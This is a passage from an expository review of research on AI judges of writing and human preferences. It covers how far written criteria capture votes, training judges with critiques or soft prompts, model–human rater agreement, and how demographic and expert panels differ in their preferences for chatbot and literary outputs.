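If the trained judge uses information that a written explanation leaves out, a better explanation might include it. Fein and colleagues used a small program to find 32 features that distinguished winning stories from losing ones, such as a protagonist's inner thoughts or dark humour in the dialogue. A simple model using only these features picked the winner 61.2% of the time, though a longer list might do better.

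Spangher and colleagues looked for longer lists in 42 tasks, using 2.8 million texts and 317 million recorded judgments. They treat a preference as a sum:

preference = what a program can check + what words can state + what only training on choices captures + noise and personal taste.

For a paper that other researchers later cite, a program might check whether the experiments can be repeated, and a written criterion might cover whether the paper compares its method with suitable alternatives. These checks might not measure how elegantly the paper presents its ideas.

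To measure the parts, the researchers built three models for each task. The first used only the results of programs. The second also used written criteria, which a language model applied to each text. The third, the full model, was a version of Llama-3.1-8B that read the text itself, along with the scores on the criteria, and learned directly from people's choices. The share of the preference that words and programs can state is then

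stated share = (AUROC of the criteria model − 0.5) / (AUROC of the full model − 0.5).

For upvotes on r/WritingPrompts, the criteria model had an AUROC of 0.665 and the full model 0.792. Subtracting the chance level of 0.5 from each gives a stated share of 0.165 / 0.292, or about 57%.

This calculation could be misleading. The criteria model would score too low if the search had missed good criteria, and the full model would score too high if it had learned cues unrelated to quality.

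Spangher and colleagues used four methods to search for criteria. One shows a language model some texts with their outcomes and asks it to propose what separates the winners from the losers. The researchers then reworded each criterion until a model applied it consistently, without checking whether it predicted the outcome.

They estimated the value of undiscovered criteria with a method that ecologists use to estimate how many species a survey has missed. If most of the proposals in the latest round of searching are repeats, few criteria are probably left to find. Write G for the accuracy gained in the last round and μ for the share of that round's proposals that were new. The remaining gain should be at most about

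G × μ / (1 − μ).

Suppose the last round raised the AUROC by 0.004 and a quarter of its proposals were new. Each later round should add about a quarter as much as the one before, for a total further gain of about 0.0013. This estimate assumes that the search finds the most important criteria first. The researchers tested the estimate by cutting earlier searches short, and the later gains stayed within it at all 30 points they tried. On r/WritingPrompts, going from 8 criteria to 144 raised the AUROC from 0.607 to 0.665, with an estimated limit of 0.668.

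Misleading cues, like the curly quotation marks that gave away the New Yorker's finalists, can predict votes without measuring quality. Spangher and colleagues looked for cues from outside the text, such as the time of posting, and for cues that predicted votes only because they were correlated with something else. First-person narration, for example, might seem popular only because horror prompts attract both first-person stories and upvotes. They also asked a language model whether each feature measured quality or merely the circumstances of the text. As a check, they planted a footnote mark in 55% of the popular jokes and 15% of the others, and their tests detected it. They then deleted misleading cues from the texts, compared only texts that shared them, or subtracted their effect from the models' scores.

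Removing misleading cues greatly changes the size of the unexplained part. For stories on r/WritingPrompts, it lowered the full model's AUROC from 0.79 towards an estimated limit of 0.73. Spangher and colleagues put the unexplained share at 34% to 43%, but their two estimated limits, 0.668 and 0.73, imply only about 27%.

No other attempted repair fully closed the gap. Better wording for the criteria added at most 0.05 to the AUROC, and using an ideal model to apply them would have added at most 0.031. Combining the criteria more flexibly made no difference. Neither did writing separate criteria for different kinds of story, which might have helped if horror readers and comedy readers wanted opposite things.

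### Which votes are hardest to put into words

In coding, mathematics, journalism and law, programs and written criteria typically captured at least 85% of what the full model could predict, but only 72% for one coding task. In humour, fiction and peer review, they captured 61% to 85%.

Community votes were the hardest preferences to put into words, and experts' selections of a few winners were the easiest. This difference was unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.011 across 28 tasks), but its size varied between fields. In academic research, the stated share was 64% for prizes, 61% for conference acceptance and 58% for citations. The gap was much larger in fiction, where criteria predicted which stories would appear on best-of lists as well as the full model did, but captured only 57% of the signal in readers' upvotes.

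The unexplained part also tended to grow with the number of people making a judgment, with a rank correlation (ρ) of 0.46. Spangher and colleagues connect this with the sociologist Harry Collins's idea of collective tacit knowledge, which members of a group share and learn by taking part. The result is suggestive, but a correlation of this size leaves most of the variation unexplained. The largest crowds in the data are also mostly people voting on websites, while the smallest include editors and prize juries. With only 28 tasks, it is hard to separate the effect of a crowd's size from that of who is in it and how they vote.

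Jokes were easier to explain than Spangher and colleagues had expected. Written criteria captured about 85% of the predictable signal in upvotes on r/Jokes. One of the two strongest criteria was misdirection followed by a reveal, a recognisable reason to find a joke funny. The other was "virality/shareability", which is closer to a forecast of the vote than a reason for it. A language model may be able to guess which jokes spread because it has read so many. So a model given the right questions can predict much of this crowd's taste, but that doesn't mean anyone has explained why the jokes are funny.

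Even when people can state their criteria, the criteria for one audience may not suit another. Spangher and colleagues ranked criteria by how well each predicted a paper's citations, and again by how well each predicted prizes. The two rankings correlated only weakly (0.47). A rubric based on what prize committees reward would therefore be a poor guide to what researchers cite, even though many of the same people do both.

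### What a rubric leaves out when it selects work

The gap affects which items a judge picks. Spangher and colleagues took groups of texts in which people had chosen a winner, such as several stories for one prompt, and compared how often the full model and the criteria model picked that winner. The full model did so more often in 13 of 16 tasks, with a lead of 6 percentage points for story upvotes and 17 for citations.

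In a further test, three language models wrote new stories and answers, which the full model and the criteria model each ranked. The full model's top choice fell, on average, around the 70th percentile of the criteria model's ranking, while the criteria model's top choice fell only around the 60th percentile of the full model's. For one prompt about a necromancer, the criteria model ranked a scene between a master and an apprentice, with plenty of dialogue and a clear payoff, above a first-person account with no dialogue and a stronger voice. The full model reversed that order. Over 7,236 generated stories, the criteria model still gave higher ranks to escalation, payoff and dialogue, and the full model to rhythm, subtext and ambiguity.

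If a developer used the written criteria to select stories or train on them, the results might become more eventful and lose some of the voice that readers had rewarded. But nobody asked readers to judge the generated stories, and the researchers did not train a writing model with either judge. Both judges could be wrong about text unlike anything the voters had seen, as Fein and colleagues' judge seems to have been.

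### What the unexplained part might be

Spangher and colleagues identify the unexplained part by what their criteria fail to predict. By ruling out other explanations, they argue that it may be tacit knowledge, meaning knowledge that people have but cannot put into words, though they are careful not to call it that. They have not shown that any person holds it as tacit knowledge, and they cannot tell whether it comes from bodily experience or group membership, the two sources that Collins distinguishes.

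The researchers took their criteria from automatic searches and a collection of 53,413 existing ones. No expert in any of the fields wrote a rubric for the study, and an experienced editor might be able to state something the searches missed. A language model applied every written criterion, so "articulable" here means explainable to that model. For most tasks the researchers had only combined verdicts, so they could not distinguish an unstated taste that all the voters shared from differences between individual voters.

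For each task with a large unexplained part, two people read 50 texts and could often name what the texts had in common. Many were clearly written, had a twist or took an unusual approach. Naming these qualities is easier than writing instructions that let a model recognise a good twist. Some qualities, such as the novelty of a story's idea, also depend on what else the community has read. A model that scores one story at a time against a rubric may be unable to detect that a hundred others used the same ending.

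AI judges can have a similar gap. *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith, 2026) collected the verdicts of GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash on 27,734 pairs of chatbot answers. The method that gave the most describable features found 32 differences between answers, 18 of which could be reliably described in words. These features predicted the models' choices with an AUROC of 0.61 to 0.66. Features that a neural network learned from the choices reached 0.81 to 0.84, but at most six of those could be reliably described. This search was much smaller than Spangher and colleagues', so longer lists might close more of the gap. Still, a short list of reasons failing to predict a set of choices doesn't show that a human community was needed to produce those choices.

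Wedgwood and colleagues also found features that people and models weighed differently. All three models tended to prefer answers that focused on concrete structures and measurable processes over ones that embraced flexibility and uncertainty, while people leaned slightly the other way. A judge might therefore accurately describe one answer as more concrete, but choose the answer that people liked less because it gave concreteness the wrong weight for this audience.

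### Where reasoning helps

Some experiments have found that reasoning improves a judge of writing. WritingPreferenceBench, released in 2025, contains 1,800 pairs of creative pieces in English and Chinese, matched for correctness and length, with preferences from human annotators. Reward models that output only a score averaged 52.7% accuracy, barely better than guessing, while a reward model that wrote out its reasoning reached 81.8%. This is almost the reverse of the result on r/WritingPrompts.

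Differences in training data could explain much of the conflict between the two experiments. Fein and colleagues trained their score-only judges on votes from the same community that supplied the test. A general reward model has learned from other people's choices, often about whether a chatbot's answer is correct and helpful. When the answers are equally correct, it may have little basis for choosing between them. Reasoning could then help by directing the judge to literary qualities it would otherwise ignore. A judge that has already learned a community's votes needs this help less, and written reasons may pull it back towards general standards.

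Human annotators who read two pieces to compare them may also judge differently from Reddit members who upvote a story and move on. Annotators are more likely to have reasons in mind, so a judge that looks for reasons may come closer to their verdicts.

Training can also separate a judge's reasons from its vote. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, trained judges partly on human-written critiques to address a problem with rewarding only the verdict. With two options, a judge can be right half the time by luck, and training then reinforces any poor reasoning that came before the lucky answer.

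Their method first turns a human critique into a short list of points that a good critique should cover. A checking model then labels each point as matched, missing or incorrect in the judge's own critique. If m points match, u are missing and e are incorrect, the critique's score is

q = 2m / (2m + u + 2e).

A critique that gets three points right, misses one and gets one wrong scores 6 / (6 + 1 + 2), or about 0.67. The judge receives this score as a bonus only if its verdict is also right, as in the caption training of Vural and colleagues. Li and colleagues had human critiques for 12,000 of their 60,000 training pairs, so they trained a second model to write lists of points for the rest.

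The table gives the results on LitBench for two open models.

| Training | Qwen3-4B | Gemma3-12B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.8% | 67.0% |
| Imitating human critiques | 60.5% | 63.8% |
| Rewards for the right verdict only | 63.3% | 66.7% |
| Direct training on preferred answers (DPO) | 64.3% | 69.3% |
| Rewards for the right verdict and a good critique | 65.7% | 69.6% |

Imitating human-written critiques made both judges worse. This fits the result from Fein and colleagues and suggests that imitation itself was part of the problem, not just the quality of GPT-4.1's explanations. Rewarding good critiques together with correct verdicts improved on the untrained models by less than three points. For Gemma, it was almost no better than DPO, a standard method that did not reward critique quality.

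The gains were larger on five of the six other tests. On HelpSteer3, a set of chatbot comparisons whose annotators also supplied the critiques, the gains were 5.0 and 6.4 points. Critiques from one group of people seem to help most with verdicts of a similar kind. These critiques may contain little about what Reddit readers want from a story.

None of these judges came close to the 78% reached by the judges that Fein and colleagues trained. Fein and colleagues used only votes on stories, while Li and colleagues mixed such votes with data on coding, mathematics, safety and general questions. The models and training methods also differed, so the gap alone doesn't show that critiques are less useful than votes.

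Human critiques improved the judge's reasons. When Li and colleagues trained Gemma without the reward for good critiques, 25.8% of its correct verdicts on HelpSteer3 came with a critique that mostly missed the human annotator's main argument, compared with 17.1% with the reward. GPT-5.5 assessed the critiques, so these figures depend on another model's reading. Still, they are evidence that a judge can match people's choices while giving reasons those people would not have given.

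The caption contest fits the same account. Explanations slightly improved the fine-tuned GPT-4o judge, but another model wrote them and the judge read them as input. The judge did not have to learn to write them, and training on the votes could teach it which parts to ignore.

To find the cause of the loss that Fein and colleagues found, researchers could train one model on the LitBench votes in three ways. One version would answer at once, another would imitate written explanations, and a third would reason freely and receive a reward only when it picked the readers' favourite. If the third version matched or beat the first, imitation would explain the loss. If it did worse, putting this crowd's taste into words would be a more likely cause.

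### Learning a rating policy without words

A developer can also instruct a judge without using words. A language model converts each piece of text into a list of numbers before processing it. Soft prompt tuning adds extra lists at the start and adjusts them during training, leaving the model itself unchanged. These lists work like an instruction, but they don't correspond to any sentence a person could read.

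In *Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of LLM Judges to Human Annotation Policy*, Janusko, Kleinkop and colleagues (2026) used this method to imitate a group of annotators. Three people had rated each reply from a shopping chatbot for bias, toxicity and personalisation, on a scale from 1 to 5. The researchers trained 32 of these extra lists, known as virtual tokens, on the rounded average ratings of 9,615 replies. For Llama 3.1 8B, this meant learning about 131,000 numbers, compared with the model's 8 billion.

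The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Adding the trained tokens to a short written rubric improved agreement for all four models on all three qualities. A very small Qwen model gained the most, with its alpha for toxicity rising from −0.75 to 0.74. The 9-billion-parameter Qwen model agreed more closely with the annotators than GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.6 Terra did, though those two had only the written rubric.

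Janusko and colleagues then removed the rubric, leaving only the virtual tokens to indicate what to rate. The larger Qwen model did slightly better without it on all three qualities, although the researchers also changed how they read its answers, which may explain the improvement. Llama 3.1 8B did worse, and its alpha for toxicity fell from 0.75 to 0.58. At least one model could therefore learn how these annotators rated replies without a description of the task.

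The annotators' policy may still have been possible to put into words. Replacing the short rubric with the annotators' full guidelines raised the larger Qwen model's alpha for toxicity from −0.40 to 0.76 without any training. Part of the problem was the scale, which Llama 3.1 8B had partly reversed. Inverting that model's toxicity ratings changed its alpha from −0.54 to 0.39. The researchers say they cannot separate what the tokens encode about the task from what they encode about the scale or the annotators' habits.

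Toxicity and personalisation are also not matters of taste in the way that jokes are, and three annotators following guidelines reveal little about a crowd's preferences. But the method would suit a developer who serves several communities, because each community could have its own small set of numbers for the same underlying model. Swapping the sets between communities would show whether each set had captured its own community's taste.

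### When models agree with one another

A developer without votes from the target population can trust a verdict shared by several models only if the models agree for the same reasons that people would. In Cards Against Humanity, models agreed with one another on which card to pick far more often than they agreed with the players.

Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026) examined the problem in *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, using answers to everyday questions in eight Indian languages. Three people and five models, including GPT-4 and Grok 4, rated 1,182 answers. The researchers calculated the correlation between each pair of raters, where 1 means ratings rise and fall together perfectly and 0 means no relation.

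| Quality rated | Models with one another | People with one another | Models with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linguistic acceptability | 0.356 | 0.357 | 0.207 |
| Hallucinations | 0.349 | 0.364 | 0.239 |
| Task quality | 0.530 | 0.474 | 0.418 |

On the first two qualities, the models agreed with one another about as much as people did, but their agreement with people was only 58% and 66% of the agreement between people. On task quality, which concerned whether an answer met requirements that raters could check, the figure was 88%. Someone who saw only the models' ratings on the first two qualities might wrongly conclude that the models were as reliable as human raters.

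The comparison is fair because every correlation is between two individual raters. The average of the three people's ratings contains less random error than one person's ratings, so it is easier to match. Comparing each model with that average would have raised its correlation on task quality from 0.418 to 0.519 and made the models seem to agree with people better than people agreed with one another.

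Averaging the models' ratings helped more than the paper's conclusions suggest. The researchers compared both the models and one of the three people with the average of the other two people. On linguistic acceptability, the correlation with that average was about 0.25 for one model, 0.38 for all five models combined, and 0.43 for the person. Extending the trend, the researchers estimate that even an unlimited panel of such models would reach only about 0.40. On hallucinations, the estimated limit is about 0.43 and the person's correlation is about 0.44, a gap too small to establish by extending a trend from five models. Still, on these two qualities a panel of models at best matched one extra person, and measuring how close it came required the people's ratings.

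The researchers also trained three open models on human ratings of medical answers in Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam. Before training, the models used a much narrower range of scores than people did. Training corrected the range, but the average correlation with people rose only from 0.08 to 0.13. The best result, 0.18, came from also giving a trained model some examples with human ratings when it judged. This is a much weaker effect than training had on the story votes. One possible reason is that the dataset merged the medical ratings of 15 annotators without recording who gave which. If the annotators disagreed with one another, no judge could have matched the merged ratings closely, but without the separate ratings there is no way to tell how high a correlation was possible.

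## Surveys and panels that compare populations

Votes on a website, like the merged ratings of the medical answers, usually come without any record of who gave them. A comment's score of 90 therefore doesn't show whether young and old members liked it equally, or whether people outside the forum would have liked it at all.

### Knowing who is judging

A panel is a set of people whom researchers recruit and question about themselves. A code number links each person's judgements to a profile, which may include age, country, education or politics. Researchers can then compare groups and measure how much people disagree within each one. They can also recalculate a result for a different population by weighting each group by its share of the census rather than of the panel. If the votes on captions X and Y had been recorded with each voter's group, anyone could have calculated how a population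 split evenly between the groups would choose.

Weighting corrects only for traits that the researchers recorded. If people over 55 who take paid online surveys prefer different answers than other people over 55 do, weighting by age won't remove the difference. Several of the panels described here have this limitation because their members came from Prolific, a company that sells researchers access to participants.

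### Chatbot ratings from 75 countries

Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, linked ratings of chatbot answers to detailed profiles of the raters, which they believe nobody had done before. In late 2023 they used Prolific to recruit 1,500 English speakers born in 75 countries. Two samples, from the United Kingdom and the United States, roughly matched the census on age, gender and ethnicity. They asked each participant to hold six conversations: two about anything, two about something that reflected their values, and two about something controversial. Up to four of 21 models answered each opening message, and the participant rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect".

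The models' ranking depended on where the raters came from. Google's PaLM 2 ranked four places lower among Americans than it did overall. A small Llama model fell seven places in Asia, and a small Mistral model rose seven places in Africa. But these are the largest changes among many models and regions, and some of them must be due to chance. When Kirk and colleagues drew random samples of 100 people, the rankings were noisy and the top ten models were hard to separate.

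People in different places also talked about different things. Americans brought up abortion more often than people from any other region. A model that handles abortion badly could therefore rank lower in the United States even if people everywhere would have rated each answer the same way. The researchers reduced this problem by using equal numbers of each type of conversation, but participants still chose their own topics.

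### The same answers in five countries

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) avoided the problem by showing everyone answers from the same set. The polling company YouGov recruited 15,000 people, 3,000 each from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, matching each country's population on age, gender, education and region. The researchers, most of them at Meta, prepared 60 everyday prompts, such as a request for a catchy headline for a blog post about a holiday in Miami. Each participant saw 20 prompts and chose the best of four short replies to each.

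For most prompts, three of the four replies differed along one of two dimensions that Inglehart and Welzel found in the World Values Survey, a long-running international poll. The first dimension runs from traditional values, such as religion and deference to authority, to secular and rational ones. The second runs from "survival" values, which stress physical and economic security, to self-expression. One reply leaned toward each end of the dimension, a third was balanced, and the fourth was a Llama model's default answer. Scores on the first dimension ran from 0 for a participant who always picked the traditional reply to 1 for one who always picked the secular reply.

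The five countries had very similar score distributions, even though the same dimensions separate countries well in the original poll. The researchers suspect this is because the prompts were about everyday matters. The poll asks about God, abortion and national pride, which have little to do with a prompt about a Miami headline. Similar scores could still hide some differences, because each score averages over prompts. For example, the French might favour the traditional reply to one prompt and Brazilians the traditional reply to another.

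Individual scores varied widely within each country, but some of that variation must be chance. About 14 of each participant's 20 prompts concerned the two dimensions, roughly seven for each, and the researchers left out any prompt on which the participant had picked the default answer. If everyone chose at random among the other three replies, scores would have a standard deviation of about 0.15 even with seven choices per dimension. Roughly a third of participants would then score below 0.35 or above 0.65 despite having no preferences.

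The same problem affects the paper's best-known figure, that 21 language models match only 41% of human preferences. The researchers scored the models' own answers to the prompts, and in English nearly all the models leaned towards secular and self-expression values. The 41% is the share of people whose scores fell in the same region of the chart as the models', not a rate of agreement. A model's score averaged its answers to all the prompts, while a person's averaged only a handful of choices, so people's scores would have varied more even if their underlying preferences were as uniform as the models'. It is harder to explain the models' lean in one direction this way.

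That lean affects what a judge can learn from votes. Suppose someone tells a chatbot about a bereavement, and one group of users would prefer a reply that draws on faith while another would prefer a secular one. If the chatbot offers four replies and all are secular, both groups may vote the same way and appear to share a preference. When the models wrote four answers to a prompt independently, only 15% of the sets included a traditional answer, on average, and 30% included one that reflected survival values. Asking a model to write four answers together, with diverse values, raised these figures to 60% and 53%.

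Zhang, Milli and colleagues used this method to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, so other researchers can measure how much people disagree about the same answers. The team also tested the method by training models on prompts from PRISM, with GPT-4o choosing the answers that best fitted a given value. Models trained on the diverse sets reflected the value better than the original models did in about 70% to 90% of comparisons, whereas training on independently written answers barely moved the models towards it.

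### Age, politics and chatbot rankings

*Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) describes HUMAINE, an ongoing comparison of chatbots run by Prolific, where all three authors work. They recruited 23,404 people in the United Kingdom and the United States, in 22 groups defined by country and by age, ethnicity or politics. Each participant sent the same messages to two unnamed models, on a topic they chose, for at least three turns. The participant then picked a winner or a tie overall and on each of four qualities, such as communication style. After the researchers weighted the results to match census data, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked first of 28 models.

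Age made the most difference to the rankings. A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those aged 55 or over. In the United Kingdom, it ranked second and tenth in the same age groups. Because the groups were of similar size, chance alone is unlikely to explain why age mattered about twice as much as politics or ethnicity.

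However, ranks can exaggerate a difference in taste. Many of the lower-ranked models were too close to separate statistically, so a small change in the votes could move one of them several places.

Petrova and colleagues criticise voting sites that rely on anonymous, self-selected visitors. The criticism is reasonable, but Prolific sells the alternative, and its paid participants also choose to take part.

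### What the 1% measures

A later report on the same project seems to contradict the finding about age. According to Prolific's *The State of HUMAINE*, which covers 51 models and 23,707 people up to June 2026, age, country, education and ethnicity together explain about 1% of "how people judge".

Prolific studied how people judge, rather than which answer they prefer, by sorting votes according to how the four specific ratings related to the overall choice. In about 42% of votes, nearly all of the ratings favoured the overall winner. In another 41%, the winner was rated higher on some qualities and tied on the rest. In the remaining 17%, the participant chose a winner despite rating the other model higher on at least one quality. People tended to repeat their own pattern, but the patterns had almost no relation to demographics, with an association of about 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. The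 only result Prolific explicitly reports as 1% concerns how much people wrote in optional comments.

Two groups can judge in the same style but have opposite tastes. Suppose every young participant prefers model A on all four qualities, and every older participant prefers model B on all four. Age then explains all of the variation in choice but none of the variation in style, because each participant preferred a single model on all four qualities.

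Prolific also tried to predict which answer participants would choose. Using features of the conversation, such as length, hedging and quality as rated by a language model, it was right about 66% of the time. Adding information about the participant barely helped. From this and other evidence, Prolific concludes that people mostly agree on which answer is better. But participants chose their own topics, so hardly any two can have judged the same pair of answers, and the data don't directly measure agreement. The other 34% of choices might reflect tastes that the features miss, or people might choose differently if asked again. To find out, Prolific plans to give the same people the same comparisons twice.

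Demographics can also explain very little about individuals and still change a group's verdict. Suppose 55% of group 1 and 45% of group 2 prefer answer A, and the groups are equal in size. Overall, 50% prefer A, and each group differs from that by 5 points. The share of the variation in choices that group membership explains is

0.05² / (0.5 × 0.5) = 0.01.

Group membership explains 1% of the variation in preferences, but the two groups have opposite majorities. A judge that always sided with group 1's majority on such pairs would always side against group 2's. If 75% of group 1 and 65% of group 2 had preferred A, membership would again explain about 1%, but one judge could match both majorities.

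Prolific gives much the same explanation, calling demographics "weak for the individual and real in the aggregate". In its data, DeepSeek's models and Qwen's flagship rank three to four places higher in the United States than in the United Kingdom, and the reverse is true of Claude Opus and OpenAI's chat models. Ties in the earlier HUMAINE data are another example. Their share rose from 9.7% among the youngest participants to 12.5% among the oldest, which Petrova and colleagues report as a 29% rise in indecision. Age would explain about 0.2% of the variation in whether people in those two groups call a tie.

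### Group differences on contested subjects

Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, report what look like much larger differences. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany through Prolific to rate chatbot answers to prompts about gender. The answers came from a model without safety training, and some were offensive. Men rated the answers 18% less toxic than women did, and Black participants rated them 44% more emotionally aware than White participants did. Participants in their fifties rated them about 41% less helpful than the youngest adults did.

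These percentages come from a statistical model of the odds of giving a higher rating, so they probably describe changes in odds. If a woman has a 50% chance of calling an answer toxic, an 18% reduction in the odds gives a man a 45% chance. A 44% increase in the odds would raise a 50% chance to 59%. If the ratings were yes-or-no, these differences would explain about 0.2% and 0.8% of the variation, respectively. The two projects may therefore have found effects of similar size and described them differently.

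People within each group also disagreed a lot. For toxicity, Krippendorff's alpha was between 0.33 and 0.44 within every group that Ali and colleagues tested. A judge built for women or for conservatives would still face most of the disagreement that one built for everyone faces.

The subject of the conversation probably matters too. In the first HUMAINE data, 71.5% of conversations were requests for information, and the most common topics were health, sport and technology. Liberals and conservatives have less reason to disagree about an exercise plan than about gender roles. The five-country survey is consistent with this, since differences between nations nearly disappeared on everyday prompts. But the projects also differed in their participants, models and questions, so the comparison is only suggestive.

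### Training on one group and testing on another

If groups share much of their taste, one group's answers should help to predict another's. Zhao, Dang and Grover (2024), in *Group Preference Optimization*, tested this on opinion surveys covering 22 American demographic groups and 14 countries. They added a small neural network to a language model and trained it on some of the groups to predict the rest of a group's survey answers from part of them. For a new group, they gave the network a few of that group's answers and did no further training.

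The method beat the best alternative by an average of 7.1% for the new American groups and 8.4% for the new countries. The alternatives included describing the group in a prompt and fine-tuning a model on the group's own answers. These results fit the proposal in *SharedRep-RLHF* to learn from other crowds first.

The American test was easier than it sounds, though, because its groups overlapped. They included women, people on low incomes and liberals, so a "new" group could contain many people whose answers had already counted towards a training group. The 14 countries don't overlap, so they are better evidence. Both tests used multiple-choice questions about opinions, and predicting those answers is a different task from predicting which story or joke a group will like.

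Ali and colleagues fine-tuned seven models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, on the ratings they had collected, using one group's ratings at a time and the same number of ratings from each group in a comparison. Models trained on women's ratings scored 3.5 points lower for toxicity, on a 100-point scale, than models trained on men's. This makes sense because the men were less inclined to call an answer toxic, so their ratings did less to discourage toxic answers in training. Models trained on liberals' ratings scored 4.9 points higher for emotional awareness than those trained on conservatives', and models trained on White participants' ratings scored 4.6 points higher than those trained on Black participants'.

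GPT-4o-mini scored all of these answers. The experiment therefore shows that the choice of raters changes a model's behaviour, but it doesn't show whether women preferred the model trained on women's ratings or how much men lost by using it. To find out, the researchers would have had to ask the groups to rate the finished models.

The method of handling disagreement among raters also affected the results. Training on each answer's average rating reduced toxicity by 22.9 points, while training on the majority rating reduced it by 15.8. The average may work better because it preserves some information about the minority's view. Keeping every individual rating reduced toxicity slightly more, by 24.2 points, but gave the model about three times as many examples. Using only answers on which all raters agreed reduced toxicity by 3.9 points, though this removed most of the data.

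One small experiment used PRISM to test whether training a model on a country's chat preferences would give it that country's opinions. The researchers fine-tuned a model with half a billion parameters on about 600 choices from each of four countries, using only conversations on neutral topics. They then compared each version's answers to international survey questions with the public's answers. No version matched its own country reliably better than it matched the others. A larger model or more data might give a different result, but the finding fits the evidence that everyday chat reveals little about national values.

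### What the other groups lose

Kirk and colleagues came closest to measuring how much people lose when a developer leaves out their preferences. They repeatedly drew 100 people from the American sample and picked the model those people rated highest on average. Some draws represented the whole sample, while others included only men, only White people or only people aged 45 or over. They then used the ratings from various groups of Americans to calculate how well each chosen model suited those groups.

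Letting only men choose a model generally led to a worse one for the population as a whole than letting a representative group choose. When only White people chose, the population as a whole did at least as well as with a representative group, but people who weren't White did worse. An average over the whole population would have hidden that loss. Small groups also chose worse models more often than large ones, so a sample of ten people could choose a poor model for the population it came from just by chance.

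Americans rated the most popular model highest at most 45% of the time when it appeared alongside three others. Kirk and colleagues take this as a sign that no single model will satisfy everyone. But choosing at random among four models would give 25%. By the formula that converts choices among several options into choices between two, 45% corresponds to beating a typical rival about 71% of the time, so most people would have preferred the most popular model to any one typical alternative.

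This experiment involved choosing among finished models. A developer who trains a new model on one group's votes could move it much further towards that group, and the other groups might lose more.

### Trained writers and general readers

Experts and the public may differ more than demographic groups do, since experts have spent years learning to notice things other people miss. Earlier comparisons gave only weak evidence of this, because few experts judged the New Yorker captions, and LitBench's second audience read different stories from the first. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, gave the same texts to both experts and the public.

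The experts were 28 writers from leading American master's programmes in creative writing. The general readers were 516 college graduates from the United Kingdom and the United States, recruited through Prolific. The experts and three AI models each wrote passages of up to 450 words in the style of 50 well-known authors, such as Margaret Atwood and Han Kang. In the first test, the models were given a prompt containing sample passages and a description of the author's style. In the second, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o separately on the books of each of 30 living authors. Readers then compared a human passage with an AI passage without knowing which was which. They judged which was better written and, in a separate task, which was closer to the author's style.

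The table shows how often each kind of reader chose the AI passage.

| AI passage and question | Trained writers | General readers |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted: closer to the author's style | 29% | 51% |
| Prompted: better written | 27% | 57% |
| Fine-tuned: closer to the author's style | 74% | 80% |
| Fine-tuned: better written | 58% | 70% |

Chakrabarty and colleagues mainly report odds ratios, which make the preferences look stronger than percentages do. The 74% in the table means that the trained writers chose the AI passage about 2.85 times as often as the human one, but the corresponding odds ratio is 8.16. It is larger because it divides the odds of choosing the AI passage by the odds of choosing the human passage, which amounts to squaring 2.85. The researchers give the percentages for the fine-tuned passages, and those for the prompted passages can be calculated from the odds ratios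 using the same relationship.

With the prompted passages, most general readers thought the AI's writing was better and most experts thought the human writing was better, so judges trained on each group's choices would learn opposite preferences. With the fine-tuned passages, both judges would usually favour the AI. Two populations can therefore agree on one kind of text and disagree on another, so a judge that passes a test on one kind may fail on another.

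The habits of AI prose seem to explain part of the difference. Pangram, a program that detects AI writing, flagged 97% of the prompted passages and 3% of the fine-tuned ones. The more likely Pangram rated a prompted passage to be AI-written, the less often the trained writers chose it. General readers were much less sensitive to what Pangram detected. Clichés accounted for about 16% of the link between detection and the trained writers' choices, so the writers were reacting to other things as well.

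The general readers hardly agreed with one another. When they judged how well the prompted passages were written, their agreement was 0.08 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.41 for the trained writers. Two general readers would have picked the same passage only about 55% of the time, so even a perfect judge of this crowd could match at most about 66% of its individual choices. Chakrabarty and colleagues attribute the low agreement to diverse tastes, but some readers may have chosen carelessly.

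The trained writers may also have shared a particular taste. They came from a few American programmes and had written all the human passages, although nobody judged their own work. Editors or literary critics might have chosen differently.

Chakrabarty and colleagues cite a New York Times quiz as support for their findings. More than 86,000 readers took part, and 54% preferred the AI passages. If one in ten readers were trained writers and the rest were general readers, and both groups chose at the rates the table gives for the writing quality of the prompted passages, the result would also be 54%. It would be the same if there were no trained writers and general readers had a slightly weaker preference for AI prose. The quiz had about 160 times as many readers as the experiment, but its total can't show which of these audiences took it.

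### Nine experts, nine targets

A developer who decides to follow experts still has to choose which ones. In *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026) tried to match a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, to nine experts one at a time. Three were language-technology researchers and six worked in the IT industry. The experts had scored business proposals, which AI systems had generated from patents, on six qualities, including technical validity and innovativeness. The model's score counted as correct only if it exactly matched the expert's.

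Without any information about the expert, the model matched between 2% and 34% of an expert's scores. After fine-tuning on a few of the expert's own scores, it matched between 22% and 46%. For one expert, putting examples in the prompt worked better than fine-tuning, and for others, editing a small part of the model directly worked best.

Lin and colleagues also asked the experts to write down their criteria. They first edited the model using only a description of each expert's professional background, then again with the criteria added. Adding the criteria lowered accuracy for seven of the nine experts, by as much as 13 points, left one unchanged and raised one by 2 points. The researchers suggest that the experts relied partly on knowledge they couldn't put into words. They also note that the experts wrote their criteria after scoring the proposals, so the criteria may be after-the-fact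 justifications. A small model may also have made poor use of the longer description, which larger models might handle better.

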